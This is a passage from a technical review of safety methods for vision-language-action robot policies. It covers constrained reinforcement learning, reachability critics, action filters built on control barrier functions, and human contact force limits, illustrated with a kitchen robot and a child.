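L_ref is the same error for a frozen copy of the original policy. The first term falls when the new policy reproduces the safe rollout more accurately than the frozen copy does, or the unsafe rollout less accurately. The second term keeps the new policy imitating the safe rollout. β and λ set the strength of the two terms.

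On 200 new starting positions, preference training raised the share of safe rollouts from 85.0 per cent to an average of 90.8 per cent over three runs, which reached 94.5, 89.5 and 88.5 per cent. The success rate fell from 99.5 to 98.7 per cent. Imitating safe successes helped less, giving 86 to 88 per cent safe rollouts depending on which successes were selected. A simplified version of RECAP, with safety added to its score, reached 84.0 per cent. The comparison methods had only one run each, so the gaps between them are uncertain, but all three preference runs had a higher share of safe rollouts than any of them.

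The method can only strengthen safe behaviour that the policy already sometimes shows. From three starting positions with a bowl next to a cookie box, π0.5's successes were all unsafe, so the method had no safe ones to prefer. The test also used the same ten tasks as the training. It is unknown whether the gain extends to other tasks, or to forces and tilts.

### A small trial on a real arm

The hardware evidence is limited. Fan and colleagues ran 40 trials in which a low-cost SO-101 arm had to pick up groceries and put them in a box. The arm succeeded in 26, but four of those were unsafe. In all four, the item slipped or fell before the intended release but still ended up in the box. The arm had no usable force sensing, so one of the researchers judged two of the eight families, bystander movement and grip, from video.

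A better-equipped robot could measure more. The team judges that three of the nine signals behind the eight families come directly from standard robot equipment and five need calibration. The ninth, the movement of bystander objects, such as a salt shaker near the cup a household robot is handling, needs cameras or other tracking outside the robot's joints.

### No people in the kitchen

None of the simulated scenes contains a person. The team logs the gripper's speed but doesn't score it, because speed is a poor measure of risk without the distance to someone who might be hit. The faster errands that endangered the child at the corner of the counter could therefore pass all eight limits. The team doesn't measure heat or actual spills either, so cold water and boiling tea get the same tilt limit. Fan and colleagues describe another simulator benchmark, OopsieVerse, that converts temperature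 and liquid into a damage score, but only for objects. And a robot that fetches bleach for a thirsty child breaks no physical limit, because the hazard lies in the meaning of the request.

Contact with people also needs more than one number. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, sets out force limits by body region, and ISO/TS 15066 adopted them. These are some of them:

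| Body region | Clamping | Brief impact |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | No higher allowance |
| Skull and forehead | 130 N | No higher allowance |
| Abdomen | 110 N | 220 N |
| Chest, hands and fingers | 140 N | 280 N |
| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 420 N |
| Thighs and knees | 220 N | 440 N |

The benchmark's figure of 200 N doesn't match the guide's limit for any region. It is a reasonable ceiling for a brief knock below the head, but it is too high for clamping in ten of the guide's twelve regions, and it is three times the limit for a face.

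The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to keep contact below the onset of injury. The separate pressure limits for edges and corners come from tests that measured the pressure at which 100 volunteers began to feel pain. DGUV set these limits at the third quartile of the results. If "third quartile" has its usual meaning, about three in four volunteers began to feel pain at or below that pressure, so a robot within the limit can still cause pain.

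These figures allow a rough check of the kitchen collision. If two bodies meet at speed *v* and the contact behaves like a spring of stiffness *k*, the peak force is

F = v·√(μk), with μ = m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂)

A 60-kilogram robot and a 12-kilogram child have a reduced mass μ of 10 kilograms. With the chest stiffness of 25 newtons per millimetre used in DGUV's test device, a collision at 0.9 metres per second peaks at 450 N, well over the 280 N allowed for an adult's chest. To stay within 280 N, the robot could hit the child at no more than 0.56 metres per second. Padding would lower the force, while a counter behind the child would turn the knock into clamping and halve the allowed force. The calculation also converts a force that the robot can measure only on impact into a speed that it can check beforehand or that engineers can cap in the motor controllers.

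### Which standards apply to a home robot

ISO (2025) has moved most of the requirements in ISO/TS 15066, published in 2016, into ISO 10218-2:2025, the standard for industrial robot applications. The contact limits are now in Annex M, which is informative, meaning that it offers guidance but sets no requirements. DGUV's institute has run impact tests to check limits that were based on published studies and estimated factors, as DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements* explains. New limits should use the figures in Annex M rather than those in the 2016 table.

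Even then, they would be borrowing from ISO (2025), a standard for workplaces where the people near the robot are working adults. It expressly excludes consumer products and service robots.

Experts haven't settled on the numbers for adults either. In a draft report on contact with machinery in general, ISO (2025) proposed limits of 44 N for brief contacts that may recur and 120 N for those a person experiences at most once a day. For sustained contact, it proposed 22 N and 43 N, both less than a third of the 140 N that DGUV allows on a clamped hand. The draft covers only adults and excludes contact above the shoulders or with hot or sharp surfaces. It went back to its committee in February 2026.

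ISO 13482 is the standard that fits the kitchen robot. The 2014 edition (ISO, 2014) covers personal care robots, including "mobile servant" robots, and ISO confirmed it in 2020. In mid-June 2026, ISO listed a revision, which covers service robots generally, as a final draft awaiting approval. The revision will replace the 2014 edition, so a maker should check whether it has been published before relying on either text.

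ISO is also drafting safety requirements common to industrial and service robots. According to the draft's scope, service robots may be used with people of any age or ability, but the contact limits above don't yet reflect this. A maker who needs a limit for a toddler's face can start from the adult figure of 65 N, but has to decide how far below it to go and be able to defend the choice.

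## Training the robot under safety constraints

Once engineers express a safety limit as a number, a training program can count how often the robot breaks it. If they subtract this count, called the safety cost, from the task reward, they must decide in advance how many completed errands offset one collision with a person. If the penalty is too small, the robot keeps bumping into people, and if it is too large, the robot may learn to stand still. In constrained learning, the designer sets the acceptable safety cost and the training program finds the penalty.

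### A budget for violations

The usual mathematical form is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the available actions, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The constrained version adds a cost and a budget *b*:

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] while keeping E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ b

Here *rₜ* and *cₜ* are the reward and the cost at step *t*, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over the policy's rollouts. A robot with several limits can have a separate cost and budget for each. Discounting suits costs badly because, with γ = 0.99, a collision 300 steps into an errand counts for only 5 per cent as much as the same collision at the start. Testers should therefore check the undiscounted total too.

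The Lagrangian method puts a price λ on cost. The policy learns to maximise reward minus λ times cost, and after each round of training the software adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + α·(C − b))

*C* is the average safety cost in the latest round, and α is a step size. The penalty weight rises while *C* is above the limit and falls while it is below.

Suppose the kitchen robot is limited to one contact per 100 errands. As before, the short route past the counter succeeds 95 per cent of the time and causes a contact on one errand in 20, while the wide route succeeds 80 per cent of the time with no contacts. With a penalty of λ per contact, the short route scores 0.95 − 0.05λ and the wide route 0.80, so the short route scores higher until λ reaches 3. With α = 1 and a starting penalty of zero, each round on the short route adds 0.05 − 0.01 = 0.04 to λ, so the robot takes that route for 75 rounds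 before switching to the wide one. The penalty then drops by 0.01 a round, and soon the short route scores higher again.

From then on, a robot that always picks the better route takes the short route in about one of every five rounds. Across rounds, it averages one contact per 100 errands, exactly as the budget requires. But the maker ships the policy from a single round, and that policy takes the short route either always or never.

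Real networks change more gradually, so the swings are smoother, but they are still a well-known problem. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes them to the delay between a violation and the response of the Lagrange multiplier, the weight given to violations in training. Because of this delay, the system alternates between violations and excessive caution. The paper's remedy includes an extra penalty that takes effect immediately and grows with the square of the violation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another remedy, borrowed from control engineering, in which the multiplier also responds to the size of the current violation and how fast it is changing.

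### What the average hides

A steadier penalty weight doesn't fix the method's main weakness, which is that the budget applies to average harm. Suppose the budget is 0.1 per episode, where an episode is one errand. One robot brushes somebody's sleeve on every errand, which counts as 0.1 each time. Another behaves perfectly on 99 errands and knocks a child over on the hundredth, which counts as 10. Both average 0.1 per errand, so both meet the budget, and the formula treats them as equally safe.

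Giving the fall a much higher harm score would help, if the designer thought of it. Even then, the penalty weight responds only to accidents that occur during training. In a round of 32 errands, an accident that happens once in 100 has a 72 per cent chance of not occurring at all, and the weight then decreases. A designer can also limit the average harm score over the worst 1 per cent of errands, a measure known as conditional value at risk. On that measure the first robot scores 0.1 and the second scores 10. Estimating it takes many more errands, though, because only 1 per cent of them are used.

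### Constraining a large policy

*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies the Lagrangian method to VLAs. It divides the work into four stages: modelling the hazards, eliciting unsafe behaviour, constraining the policy and assuring the result.

The modelling stage uses five rules that a simulator can check. The robot must not collide in a tight corner, hit something it saw earlier but no longer has in view, damage fragile things near its target, make a precariously placed object fall, or touch dangerous equipment such as a lit stove. Each violation adds a cost of 1. If a violation develops over several steps, the cost is added only at the last step.

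To elicit unsafe behaviour, the team built Safety-CHORES, a simulated environment that draws on 150,000 generated indoor scenes and a library of 800,000 objects. In it, a mobile robot with an arm has to find an object, pick one up, or do both. The team then trained the robot under safety constraints using the Lagrangian method, for 15 million steps on each of the simpler tasks and 25 million on the combined one. To check its safety, they tested the robot in homes it hadn't seen, under changed conditions, and on tasks it couldn't complete.

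The main comparison is with FLaRe, a method that starts from the same network and applies reinforcement learning for task success alone.

| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost per attempt, FLaRe | Cost per attempt, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.36 | 1.85 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.08 | 0.37 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.36 | 8.08 |

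The reported 83.58 per cent fall in safety cost is for the sum of the three costs. The reported 3.85 per cent gain in success is relative, and amounts to about three percentage points. So in these tasks greater safety didn't reduce success, perhaps because a robot that keeps hitting door frames also takes longer to arrive. A version of FLaRe that subtracted costs from the reward at a fixed rate did worse than SafeVLA on all three tasks, and its success on the combined task dropped to 45 per cent.

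Zhang and colleagues set the budget at 20 per cent of the safety cost that FLaRe had settled at, which allows nearly nine violations per attempt on the combined task. When they tightened it to 10 per cent on the search task, cost fell further and success dipped slightly. Setting the budget relative to FLaRe is a sensible way to compare training methods, but it has no connection to injury. A maker would have to derive the budget from contact limits, and for some hazards the only defensible budget is close to zero.

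Exposing the robot to hazards during training mattered as much as penalizing unsafe behavior. When the robot received the same training in simple one-room scenes without the built-in hazards, its safety cost on the search task was 5.01, nearly three times as high as with them, and its success rate was 64.5 per cent. Training with the hazards also made the rare bad cases less severe, although the formula doesn't require this. The safety cost of the robot's worst attempt was about a 35th of that of FLaRe's worst.

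### Under changed conditions

Zhang and colleagues changed the colours of walls and floors, the lighting and the materials of objects, first separately and then together. On the search task, the safety cost rose from 1.85 to between 2.49 and 3.21. They describe the safety benefits as largely preserved, which is fair compared with FLaRe's 12.36 under normal conditions, but all four changes pushed the policy over the task's limit of about 2.32. When the robot had to pick things up, new colours alone raised the safety cost almost fivefold, from 0.37 to 1.82. A robot that satisfies a constraint in training may therefore exceed it in homes that look different from the training homes.

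On tasks that were practically impossible, SafeVLA accumulated a safety cost of 2.20 per attempt, compared with 71.68 for FLaRe, which kept moving and colliding. Replacing words in the instruction with synonyms raised FLaRe's cost from 12.36 to 41.48, but SafeVLA's only from 1.85 to 2.51.

In another test, the team had GPT-4 find five further kinds of unsafe behaviour, such as hitting walls or getting stuck in doorways, and the constrained policy rarely showed them. But the original rules already covered at least 95 per cent of the incidents of each new kind, so the result is weak evidence of how the policy would handle different hazards.

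The team also ran a pick-up policy on a real two-armed robot and reports that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but gives no success or violation rates for the real robot.

### The worst moment still ahead

An alternative to adding up costs is to work out whether the robot can still avoid trouble. This starts from a margin ℓ(s), which is positive when state *s* is within the limit and negative when it isn't. The reachability value is the smallest margin the robot will encounter from now on if it acts as well as it can:

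V(s) = max over policies of [ min over t ≥ 0 of ℓ(sₜ) ]

The safe set contains every state with V(s) ≥ 0, from which some sequence of actions avoids every violation. In any state outside the set, a violation is unavoidable, even if the robot has not touched anything yet.

When the child stepped out in front of the kitchen robot, the gap was 60 centimetres at either speed, and a collision counter would have read zero. If the margin is the gap and the robot can only brake, V is the gap minus the stopping distance. At half a metre per second, V is 60 − 38 = 22 centimetres. At one metre per second, V is 60 − 100 = −40 centimetres, so the faster robot is already outside the safe set.

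Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, train a network to estimate this value from camera images. The network, called a safety critic, learns a value for each pair of state and action by moving its estimate towards

(1 − γ)·ℓ(s) + γ·min{ ℓ(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

where *s′* is the next state and *a′* the next action. An ordinary critic adds up rewards along the way, so many good moments can outweigh a bad one. This one keeps the smaller of the present margin and the best it can expect next, so a collision several steps ahead lowers the value of every state that leads to it unavoidably. With a finite table of states, repeated updates converge on a single correct answer. With a neural network and limited data there is no such guarantee, and Tayal and Nambi present their safety results as purely empirical.

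The critic then determines how the policy trains. If the critic's value for the policy's intended action is above a small threshold, the policy learns from task reward alone, with no safety penalty. Otherwise it ignores the reward and shifts its action in whatever direction raises the critic's value, in effect practising recovery. The Lagrangian method gives the safety penalty the same weight everywhere, whereas here the kitchen robot could cross an empty room at any speed and would learn caution only where the critic predicted danger.

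Only the strength of the recovery training still depends on an average. It rises and falls with the average cost relative to a budget. After training, the robot runs the policy without the critic, and nothing checks its movements.

### Labels from a vision-language model

The critic needs a margin for every camera frame, and nobody wants to label millions of frames by hand. Tayal and Nambi give each frame to a vision-language model with a fixed set of questions. For a wheeled robot these cover how close the nearest obstacle is, whether it lies straight ahead, whether there are signs of contact, how much of it is hidden and how much room is left to manoeuvre. The model answers each on a scale from 0 to 1. The software takes a weighted sum ρ and converts it to a margin

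ℓ = −(a·ρ + b)

after fitting *a* and *b* to a single yes-or-no label per rollout, which records whether anything unsafe happened.

The result was compared with SafeVLA in five simulated environments. A run counts as a success here only if the robot reaches the goal without any safety violation, so the success rates are lower than those Zhang and colleagues reported.

| Environment | Safe success, SafeVLA | Safe success, ShieldVLA | Cost, SafeVLA | Cost, ShieldVLA | Fall in cost |
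|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car seen from above | 0.22 | 0.32 | 2.66 | 1.30 | 51% |
| Wheeled TurtleBot in an arena | 0.34 | 0.54 | 14.6 | 6.90 | 53% |
| Safety-CHORES, finding a target | 0.59 | 0.68 | 1.82 | 1.44 | 21% |
| Safety-CHORES, fetching an object | 0.34 | 0.49 | 8.98 | 5.50 | 39% |
| Franka arm reaching past a cylinder | 0.34 | 0.45 | 13.4 | 3.50 | 74% |

Tayal and Nambi summarise this as 57 per cent lower cost and 0.13 higher success. The success figure is the average of the five gains, but the cost figure is somewhat too high, since the five percentage reductions average 48 and the summed costs fall by 55 per cent. The improvement in finding a target is also uncertain, because ShieldVLA's cost varied by about 0.23 between training runs and was 0.38 lower than the single figure for SafeVLA. ShieldVLA still had lower cost and higher success in all five environments. Its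 safe success rate never exceeded 68 per cent, which is far too low for use in a kitchen.

Tayal and Nambi tested the critic without the gate on the TurtleBot, using it and the labels in an ordinary Lagrangian penalty. Cost was 7.80, close to ShieldVLA's 6.90 and far below SafeVLA's 14.6, but success stayed at 0.33. Adding the gate raised success to 0.54. Most of the safety gain therefore seems to come from better information about danger, while the gate mainly recovers performance lost to a blanket penalty.

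The labels are unreliable. On TurtleBot frames from before contact, the scoring model with its five original questions ranked a dangerous frame above a safe one about 51 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Adding two questions that a larger model generated from wrongly ranked pairs raised the figure to 61 per cent. In the household version, the prompt states that the simulator has already detected a violation, although the method also scores safe frames, and this could easily bias the answers.

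Replacing the model's scores with a plain collision signal made the policy safer in two environments. On the TurtleBot, the penalty for unsafe behavior fell from 6.90 to 2.80, but the success rate also fell, from 0.54 to 0.31. A maker who cares more about preventing injuries than completing tasks might prefer the collision signal for that robot.

Changed colours and lighting harmed ShieldVLA less than SafeVLA. With both changed, SafeVLA's cost for finding a target rose from 1.82 to 3.27, while ShieldVLA's fell from 1.44 to 0.77. Tayal and Nambi think the critic grows more cautious when the picture is unfamiliar, but that can't be the direct cause, because the critic no longer influences the robot during these tests.

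### Practising collisions in a predicted video

Both methods learn from the robot's collisions in a simulator. *SafeDojo* (2026) replaces the simulator with a learned video model, which predicts the frames that would follow from a camera view and a proposed series of movements. The VLA proposes 16 courses of action from one starting view. A classifier scores progress on the task from the predicted frames, and a second network estimates the chance of hitting an obstacle at each of the next eight steps. The video model then supplies the next view, and the process repeats.

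Training compares 16 courses of action and favours those with more progress and less predicted contact than the others, using a Lagrange multiplier to balance the two. Each course's contact score is the average over its 16 riskiest steps, so a long harmless stretch does not dilute a collision. The safety limit applies to the average score across all 16 courses, so a single course can still exceed it.

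SafeLIBERO is a version of the LIBERO tabletop simulator with obstacles in the robot's way. With obstacles placed as in training, SafeDojo completed 53.25 per cent of SafeLIBERO tasks without a collision, compared with 45 per cent for the SafeVLA method on the same base policy. With obstacles in new positions, SafeDojo completed 49.62 per cent and SafeVLA 49.5 per cent.

In hardware tests on five tasks with Franka arms and a box in the path, SafeDojo succeeded without touching the box in 35 of 50 trials, and the SafeVLA method did so in 18. WoVR, which also trains in a video model but only for task success, completed the task in 33 of 50 trials but touched the box in 22 of those. Each method had only ten trials per task, but the gap between 35 and 18 is unlikely to be due to chance.

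All the recorded collisions came from simulation, and the real arms contributed only 50 collision-free demonstrations per task. The contact estimate covers only touching an obstacle and can't tell a light brush from a hard blow. Errors in the predicted video also build up over long tasks. The method is sensitive to tuning. On one simulated task, safe success was 38 per cent with a starting penalty of 0.1, 58 per cent at 0.2 and 26 per cent at 0.6.

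### Safer without seeing it coming

In June, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) reported in *Seeing Before Colliding* that an off-the-shelf vision-language model could warn of a collision without any training on robot data. They used CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture matches a sentence, to compare each frame of a simulated race with descriptions such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier". The score appeared to rise several steps before contact. They added the average score to the update of the penalty weight (the Lagrange multiplier) so that the weight would rise before collisions accumulated.

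In September, *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), by the same researchers, largely withdrew this explanation. None of the CLIP scores was higher in the 1 to 40 steps before a collision than at other times. Averaging a score over a whole round of training also removes the timing, so even a perfect warning signal would have been useless when averaged this way. Removing the CLIP term from the logged updates to the penalty weight changed the weight by less than 0.0004 in every run.

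Some of the safety gain remained in the hardest of three driving settings, with dense traffic and a large map, where the share of episodes whose cost exceeded four times the budget fell from 31.6 to 19.4 per cent. In the easiest setting, that share rose from 14 to 32.7 per cent. In the middle one, where the June study had found a clear benefit, it did not change detectably. The remaining possible cause is a bonus that CLIP added to the reward, but the experiments don't isolate its effect.

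Part of the gain may come from inactivity. In the hardest setting, 28.6 per cent of episodes with CLIP had no safety cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2 per cent without it. On the race track, none of the 1,000 test episodes completed even the first stage of the route, and average safety cost rose almost in step with distance travelled. A robot can lower its safety cost by doing less, so studies that report a fall in safety cost should also report how much work the robot did, as those of SafeVLA, ShieldVLA and SafeDojo do.

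These were driving and racing simulators, and ShieldVLA uses its labels differently, frame by frame. But its labels identify danger before contact only slightly better than chance, so the same mistake is still possible.

### Harm done while learning

A limit on the finished policy's safety violations doesn't limit violations during training. SafeVLA's training on the search task took 15 million steps, or at least 25,000 attempts of up to 600 steps each. Even if the robot had averaged only 1.85 violations per attempt, as the final policy did, it would have committed more than 46,000 during training. These violations do no physical damage in a simulator, but the first few in a real kitchen would end the experiment.

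Reachability methods make the conflict between learning and safety worse. As Tayal and Nambi acknowledge, the critic can learn where the safe set ends only if the policy goes near the edge. Training on a physical robot therefore means deliberately collecting near misses.

*Who Improves the Robot?* (2026), a survey of robots that improve through their own experience, describes more cautious ways to explore. In one method, a flying robot tries only controller settings that a statistical model predicts will meet a safety threshold. Another also requires a known way back before the robot enters a new state. If no available trial meets the conditions, the robot has to stop exploring. These methods work better with a few adjustable settings than with a network of billions of weights, and their safety assurances depend on the statistical model being right.

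The kitchen robot can reasonably learn about collisions in simulation and limit its real practice to speeds and forces at which a mistake can't injure anyone. Near people, it would have to move much slower during practice than the 0.56 metres per second calculated earlier for a knock to the child's chest.

### Wrong and missing costs

Constrained training reduces only the unsafe behaviour that its constraints cover. None of SafeVLA's five rules concerns people, and SafeDojo's constraint covers only obstacles. A policy could satisfy either paper's constraints and still move the robot at full speed one centimetre from a toddler.

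Costs can also be wrong. SafeVLA assigns a cost of 1 both to bumping a door frame and to dislodging a knife from the edge of a table, so a policy can stay within its cost limit by avoiding a few bumps while still dislodging knives. Its rule against touching dangerous equipment applies whatever the instruction, so a robot asked to turn off a lit stove would incur a cost for obeying. Zhang and colleagues list both problems among their limitations. They use equal costs because severity depends on the setting, which is true, but someone still has to decide how severe each event is for a home robot.

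### When the robot keeps learning

The multiplier λ is used only during training. It influences the weights the customer receives, but nothing in those weights marks which behaviors were learned for safety.

Suppose the kitchen robot leaves the factory within its contact budget, taking the short route on 20 per cent of its errands and touching someone on one errand in 100. The maker then switches on fleet learning with a reward for success only. If the robot copies its successes as in the earlier example, after ten rounds it takes the short route on 58 per cent of errands and touches someone on one errand in 34, nearly three times as often as before.

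General forgetting could have a similar effect even if the new data contains no shortcuts. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on new tasks cut a VLA's success rate on ten earlier tasks from 90.8 to 16.6 per cent. The study didn't measure safety, but a learned habit of slowing down near people is stored in the same weights as those skills. *Towards Long-Lived Robots* (2026) cites evidence from language models that reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts causes less forgetting than imitating a fixed dataset.

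However, a robot that forgets less isn't necessarily safer. Elastic weight consolidation protects old skills by penalising changes to the weights that mattered most for them. In simulated control tasks, *On the Design of Safe Continual RL Methods* (2025) found that a policy trained this way forgot less than one trained under a cost constraint but violated the safety limits heavily. Subtracting a penalty for violations from the reward made it about as safe as the constrained policy. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) found the same pattern, and there the penalty also reduced task success in one environment. The violations probably occur because the weights that matter for finishing a task aren't always the ones that keep the robot safe.

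For the safety constraint to last, the robot's maker has to keep the cost function, its penalty weight and the scenes that led to hazards in every later round of training. In simulation, this mostly takes computing time. With data from customers' homes, it works only if the robots can detect and record the contacts and near misses that the cost function is supposed to count.

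## Checking and correcting each movement before it is made

An action filter sits between the policy and the motors, so the limits don't have to be retrained after every policy update. For each movement the policy proposes, the filter calculates how fast the robot would approach each limit. If the approach is too fast, the filter substitutes the most similar movement that stays within the limit. Otherwise, it sends the proposed movement to the motors unchanged.

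### A speed cap that tightens near a person

Suppose the kitchen robot's hand must stay at least 0.3 metres from a person who is standing still. At a distance of *x* metres, the remaining margin is

h = x − 0.3

This *h* is a control barrier function. It is positive while the hand respects the limit, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. A filter that waited for *h* to reach zero would act too late, so it restricts how fast *h* may shrink:

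dh/dt ≥ −α·h

The engineer chooses the rate α, here 2 per second. If the hand approaches at speed *v*, the margin shrinks at the same speed, so dh/dt = −v and the condition becomes v ≤ 2h. At 0.5 metres from the person, the margin is 0.2 metres and the cap is 0.4 metres per second, so the filter halves a request for 0.8 metres per second. At 0.7 metres or more, it would pass the same request unchanged. The filter never slows a retreat.

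Even if the policy always moves the hand toward the limit as fast as the cap allows, the hand can't cross it. The margin then follows h(t) = h(0)·e^(−2t), so 20 centimetres shrink to 2.7 after one second and 0.4 after two, but never to zero. A higher α would let the hand work faster near people but would require harder braking.

The formula assumes the cap updates continuously, but a real filter updates it at intervals. With a check every twentieth of a second, a hand moving at 0.4 metres per second covers 2 centimetres between checks. If the filter approved a half-second action chunk at that speed, the hand would travel 20 centimetres, the whole distance available, before the next check. Filters for VLAs therefore usually check each movement within a chunk.

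### The closest permitted movement

A real hand moves in three dimensions, often under several limits at once. At every step the filter solves a small optimisation problem:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to ∇hᵢ·u + ∂hᵢ/∂t ≥ −αᵢ·hᵢ for every limit *i*

Here *u_policy* is the velocity the policy requests and *u* is the velocity the motors receive. The term ∇hᵢ·u is how fast the robot's own movement changes margin *i*, and ∂hᵢ/∂t is how fast the margin changes because something else is moving. Choosing *u* is a quadratic program, because it minimises a squared distance under conditions that are linear in *u*. If any movement meets all the conditions, exactly one is closest to the request, and a computer can usually find it within milliseconds.

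Suppose the hand is again 0.5 metres from the person, and the policy outputs a velocity of 0.8 metres per second towards the person and 0.3 sideways. The filter reduces the speed towards the person to 0.4 and leaves the sideways speed unchanged. If the person then walks towards the hand at 0.5 metres per second, the margin would shrink faster than the permitted 0.4 even if the hand stayed still, so the filter makes the hand back away at 0.1 metres per second.

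### AEGIS: a filter for the gripper

To use this on a VLA, engineers have to get *h* from camera images. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called AEGIS that does this. At the start of a task, a vision-language model uses the scene and the instruction to identify the one obstacle most likely to be in the way, such as a red milk carton. A detector finds it in the image, and depth data turn it into a cloud of points in space. The software discards the farthest 20 per cent of the points as probable noise, keeps the largest cluster and fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses it. A second ellipsoid represents the gripper, and *h* measures the gap between the two.

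The team also created SafeLIBERO, the obstacle benchmark that SafeDojo later used. It consists of 1,600 attempts across 16 tasks, each with an obstacle either near the target or across the robot's path. AEGIS raised the share of attempts without a collision from 17.1 to 68.9 per cent. Task success rose from 57.8 to 67.5 per cent, partly because the unfiltered robot often knocked an obstacle in front of the object it was supposed to pick up. When the gripper could move but not turn, AEGIS avoided collisions in 77.9 per cent of attempts. The filter's calculation took about a third of a millisecond per step.

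Two other studies support this result. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, and Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, reran AEGIS with somewhat different set-ups and measured 69 and 73 per cent avoidance respectively.

Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper can't hit the obstacle if the system has identified the right obstacle and both ellipsoids fully enclose what they represent. The robot still collided in 31 per cent of attempts. The team attributes the remaining collisions to misidentified obstacles, inaccurate positions and point clouds trimmed so much that the ellipsoid was too small. The filter also doesn't account for the rest of the arm, which sometimes hit things.

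### Recognising hazards in time

On the laptop Agarwal used, naming a hazard took 1.1 seconds and locating it took nearly half a second more, while the filter's calculation took 2 milliseconds. A toddler walking at one metre per second would move more than a metre before the model produced a name. AEGIS names its obstacle only once, at the start, so its *h* becomes wrong as soon as the obstacle moves.

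Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, found a way to skip the naming. A VLA contains many attention heads, small parts of the network that determine which regions of the image influence its output. In the VLA π0.5, one head reliably focused on the object the robot was about to handle. At every step, their filter, KNOWS, reads that head to identify the target object, which takes 0.8 milliseconds, and treats every other tracked object as an obstacle. If no object clearly stands out, it treats them all as obstacles. A segmentation network updates the objects' positions.

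The team added obstacles that moved into the robot's way over one and a half seconds. With a comparison filter that used only the obstacle's starting position, the robot collided in about 71 per cent of these attempts, hardly better than with no filter. With KNOWS, it collided in about 27 per cent. When the obstacles were stationary, KNOWS did somewhat worse than the comparison filter, with collisions in 27 per cent of attempts against 21, although the simulator gave the comparison filter the obstacle's exact starting position. KNOWS also takes 49 of the 50 milliseconds available per step, on a workstation with two powerful graphics cards.

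Excluding the target from the filter's protection is risky for an assistant robot. If the attention head picks the wrong object, the filter stops protecting that object. When the robot hands someone a cup, the target may be that person's hand, which would then need its own limits on speed and force.

Agarwal kept the slow naming step but then followed the hazard with optical flow, which tracks small patches of the image from frame to frame and takes about 3 milliseconds per update. Across six conditions, five with a moving hazard, the collision rate was 65.6 per cent without a filter, 35.7 per cent with AEGIS and 27.3 per cent with Agarwal's filter. On a real low-cost arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without. In six of 624 simulated attempts, the naming step produced a plausible but wrong name, so the filter guarded the wrong object.

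Both trackers follow only objects they found at the start, so they would miss a child who comes into the kitchen halfway through the errand. Wilkinson and colleagues avoid this problem with a filter that divides the space around the arm into small cells, uses laser scanners and stereo cameras to mark which are occupied, and keeps the arm out of those cells without identifying what is in them. Only the objects that the robot has to pick up or place something on are exempt.

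### When the distance is wrong

Suppose the robot overestimates its distance to the person by 0.1 metres. The filter calculates correctly from this wrong measurement and stops the hand at a measured distance of 0.3 metres, but the true distance is 0.2 metres, which is closer than the limit allows.

The simplest remedy is to add the largest expected error to the limit, so that the robot stops at a measured 0.4 metres. The robot then has to move more slowly, even when the measurement is right. At a measured 0.5 metres, the margin is now only 0.1 metres, so the cap drops from 0.4 to 0.2 metres per second.

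Agarwal tested how much error a filter can tolerate. The filter kept 92 per cent of its benefit when the protective ellipsoid was 25 millimetres out of place, and 73 per cent at 50 millimetres. When the hazard itself moved 50 millimetres away from where the filter had placed it, only 28 per cent of the benefit remained. For comparison, the optical-flow tracker was off by about 48 millimetres. An error of that size matters less for a 30-centimetre limit around a person than for a gripper passing close to a glass.

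The filter's model of the robot's own shape can be wrong too. A filter that covers only the gripper can let the elbow, or a pan in the robot's hand, hit something. *Full-Body Dynamic Safety for Robot Manipulators* (2026) describes a method that spreads checkpoints over the arm's surface at a fixed spacing and enlarges every obstacle by that spacing. The paper proves that if all the checkpoints stay clear of the enlarged obstacles, the surface between them stays clear of the real ones.

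Wilkinson and colleagues apply this method to a VLA and add checkpoints for whatever the robot is holding. They obtain *h* by solving Poisson's equation, whose solution here is zero on every obstacle's surface and rises smoothly in the free space between obstacles. On SafeLIBERO, the filter avoided collisions in 91.2 per cent of attempts, compared with 76.7 per cent without the checkpoints for held objects.

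The wider protection made the robot less useful. With it, the robot completed 55.5 per cent of tasks, compared with 68.1 per cent with AEGIS in the same tests. The share completed without a collision was similar, at 52.1 and 54.4 per cent respectively. The filter with fewer collisions is still the better choice in a kitchen with a toddler, because leaving an errand unfinished does less harm than hitting something while finishing it.

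The team also ran the filter on a real arm while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. In the continuous trial they report, the arm moved two bananas into a bowl, and the margin stayed positive the whole time. That arm had a fixed base, two laser scanners and two stereo cameras. A robot that carries its sensors through a cluttered home will probably see less, and the filter can't protect anything the sensors miss.

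### When the robot is heavier than its model

So far the hand has reached whatever speed the filter chose, immediately. Real joints need time and torque, so Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, filter accelerations instead. For a joint at position *q* with a stop at *q₊*, their condition in its simplest form is

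acceleration ≤ −λ·speed + (λ²/4)·(q₊ − q)

With λ = 8 per second, a joint turning at one radian per second may not accelerate once it is half a radian from its stop. At a quarter of a radian, it must slow down at 4 radians per second squared. The quadratic program combines these conditions with limits on joint speed, torque and contact between the robot's own parts.

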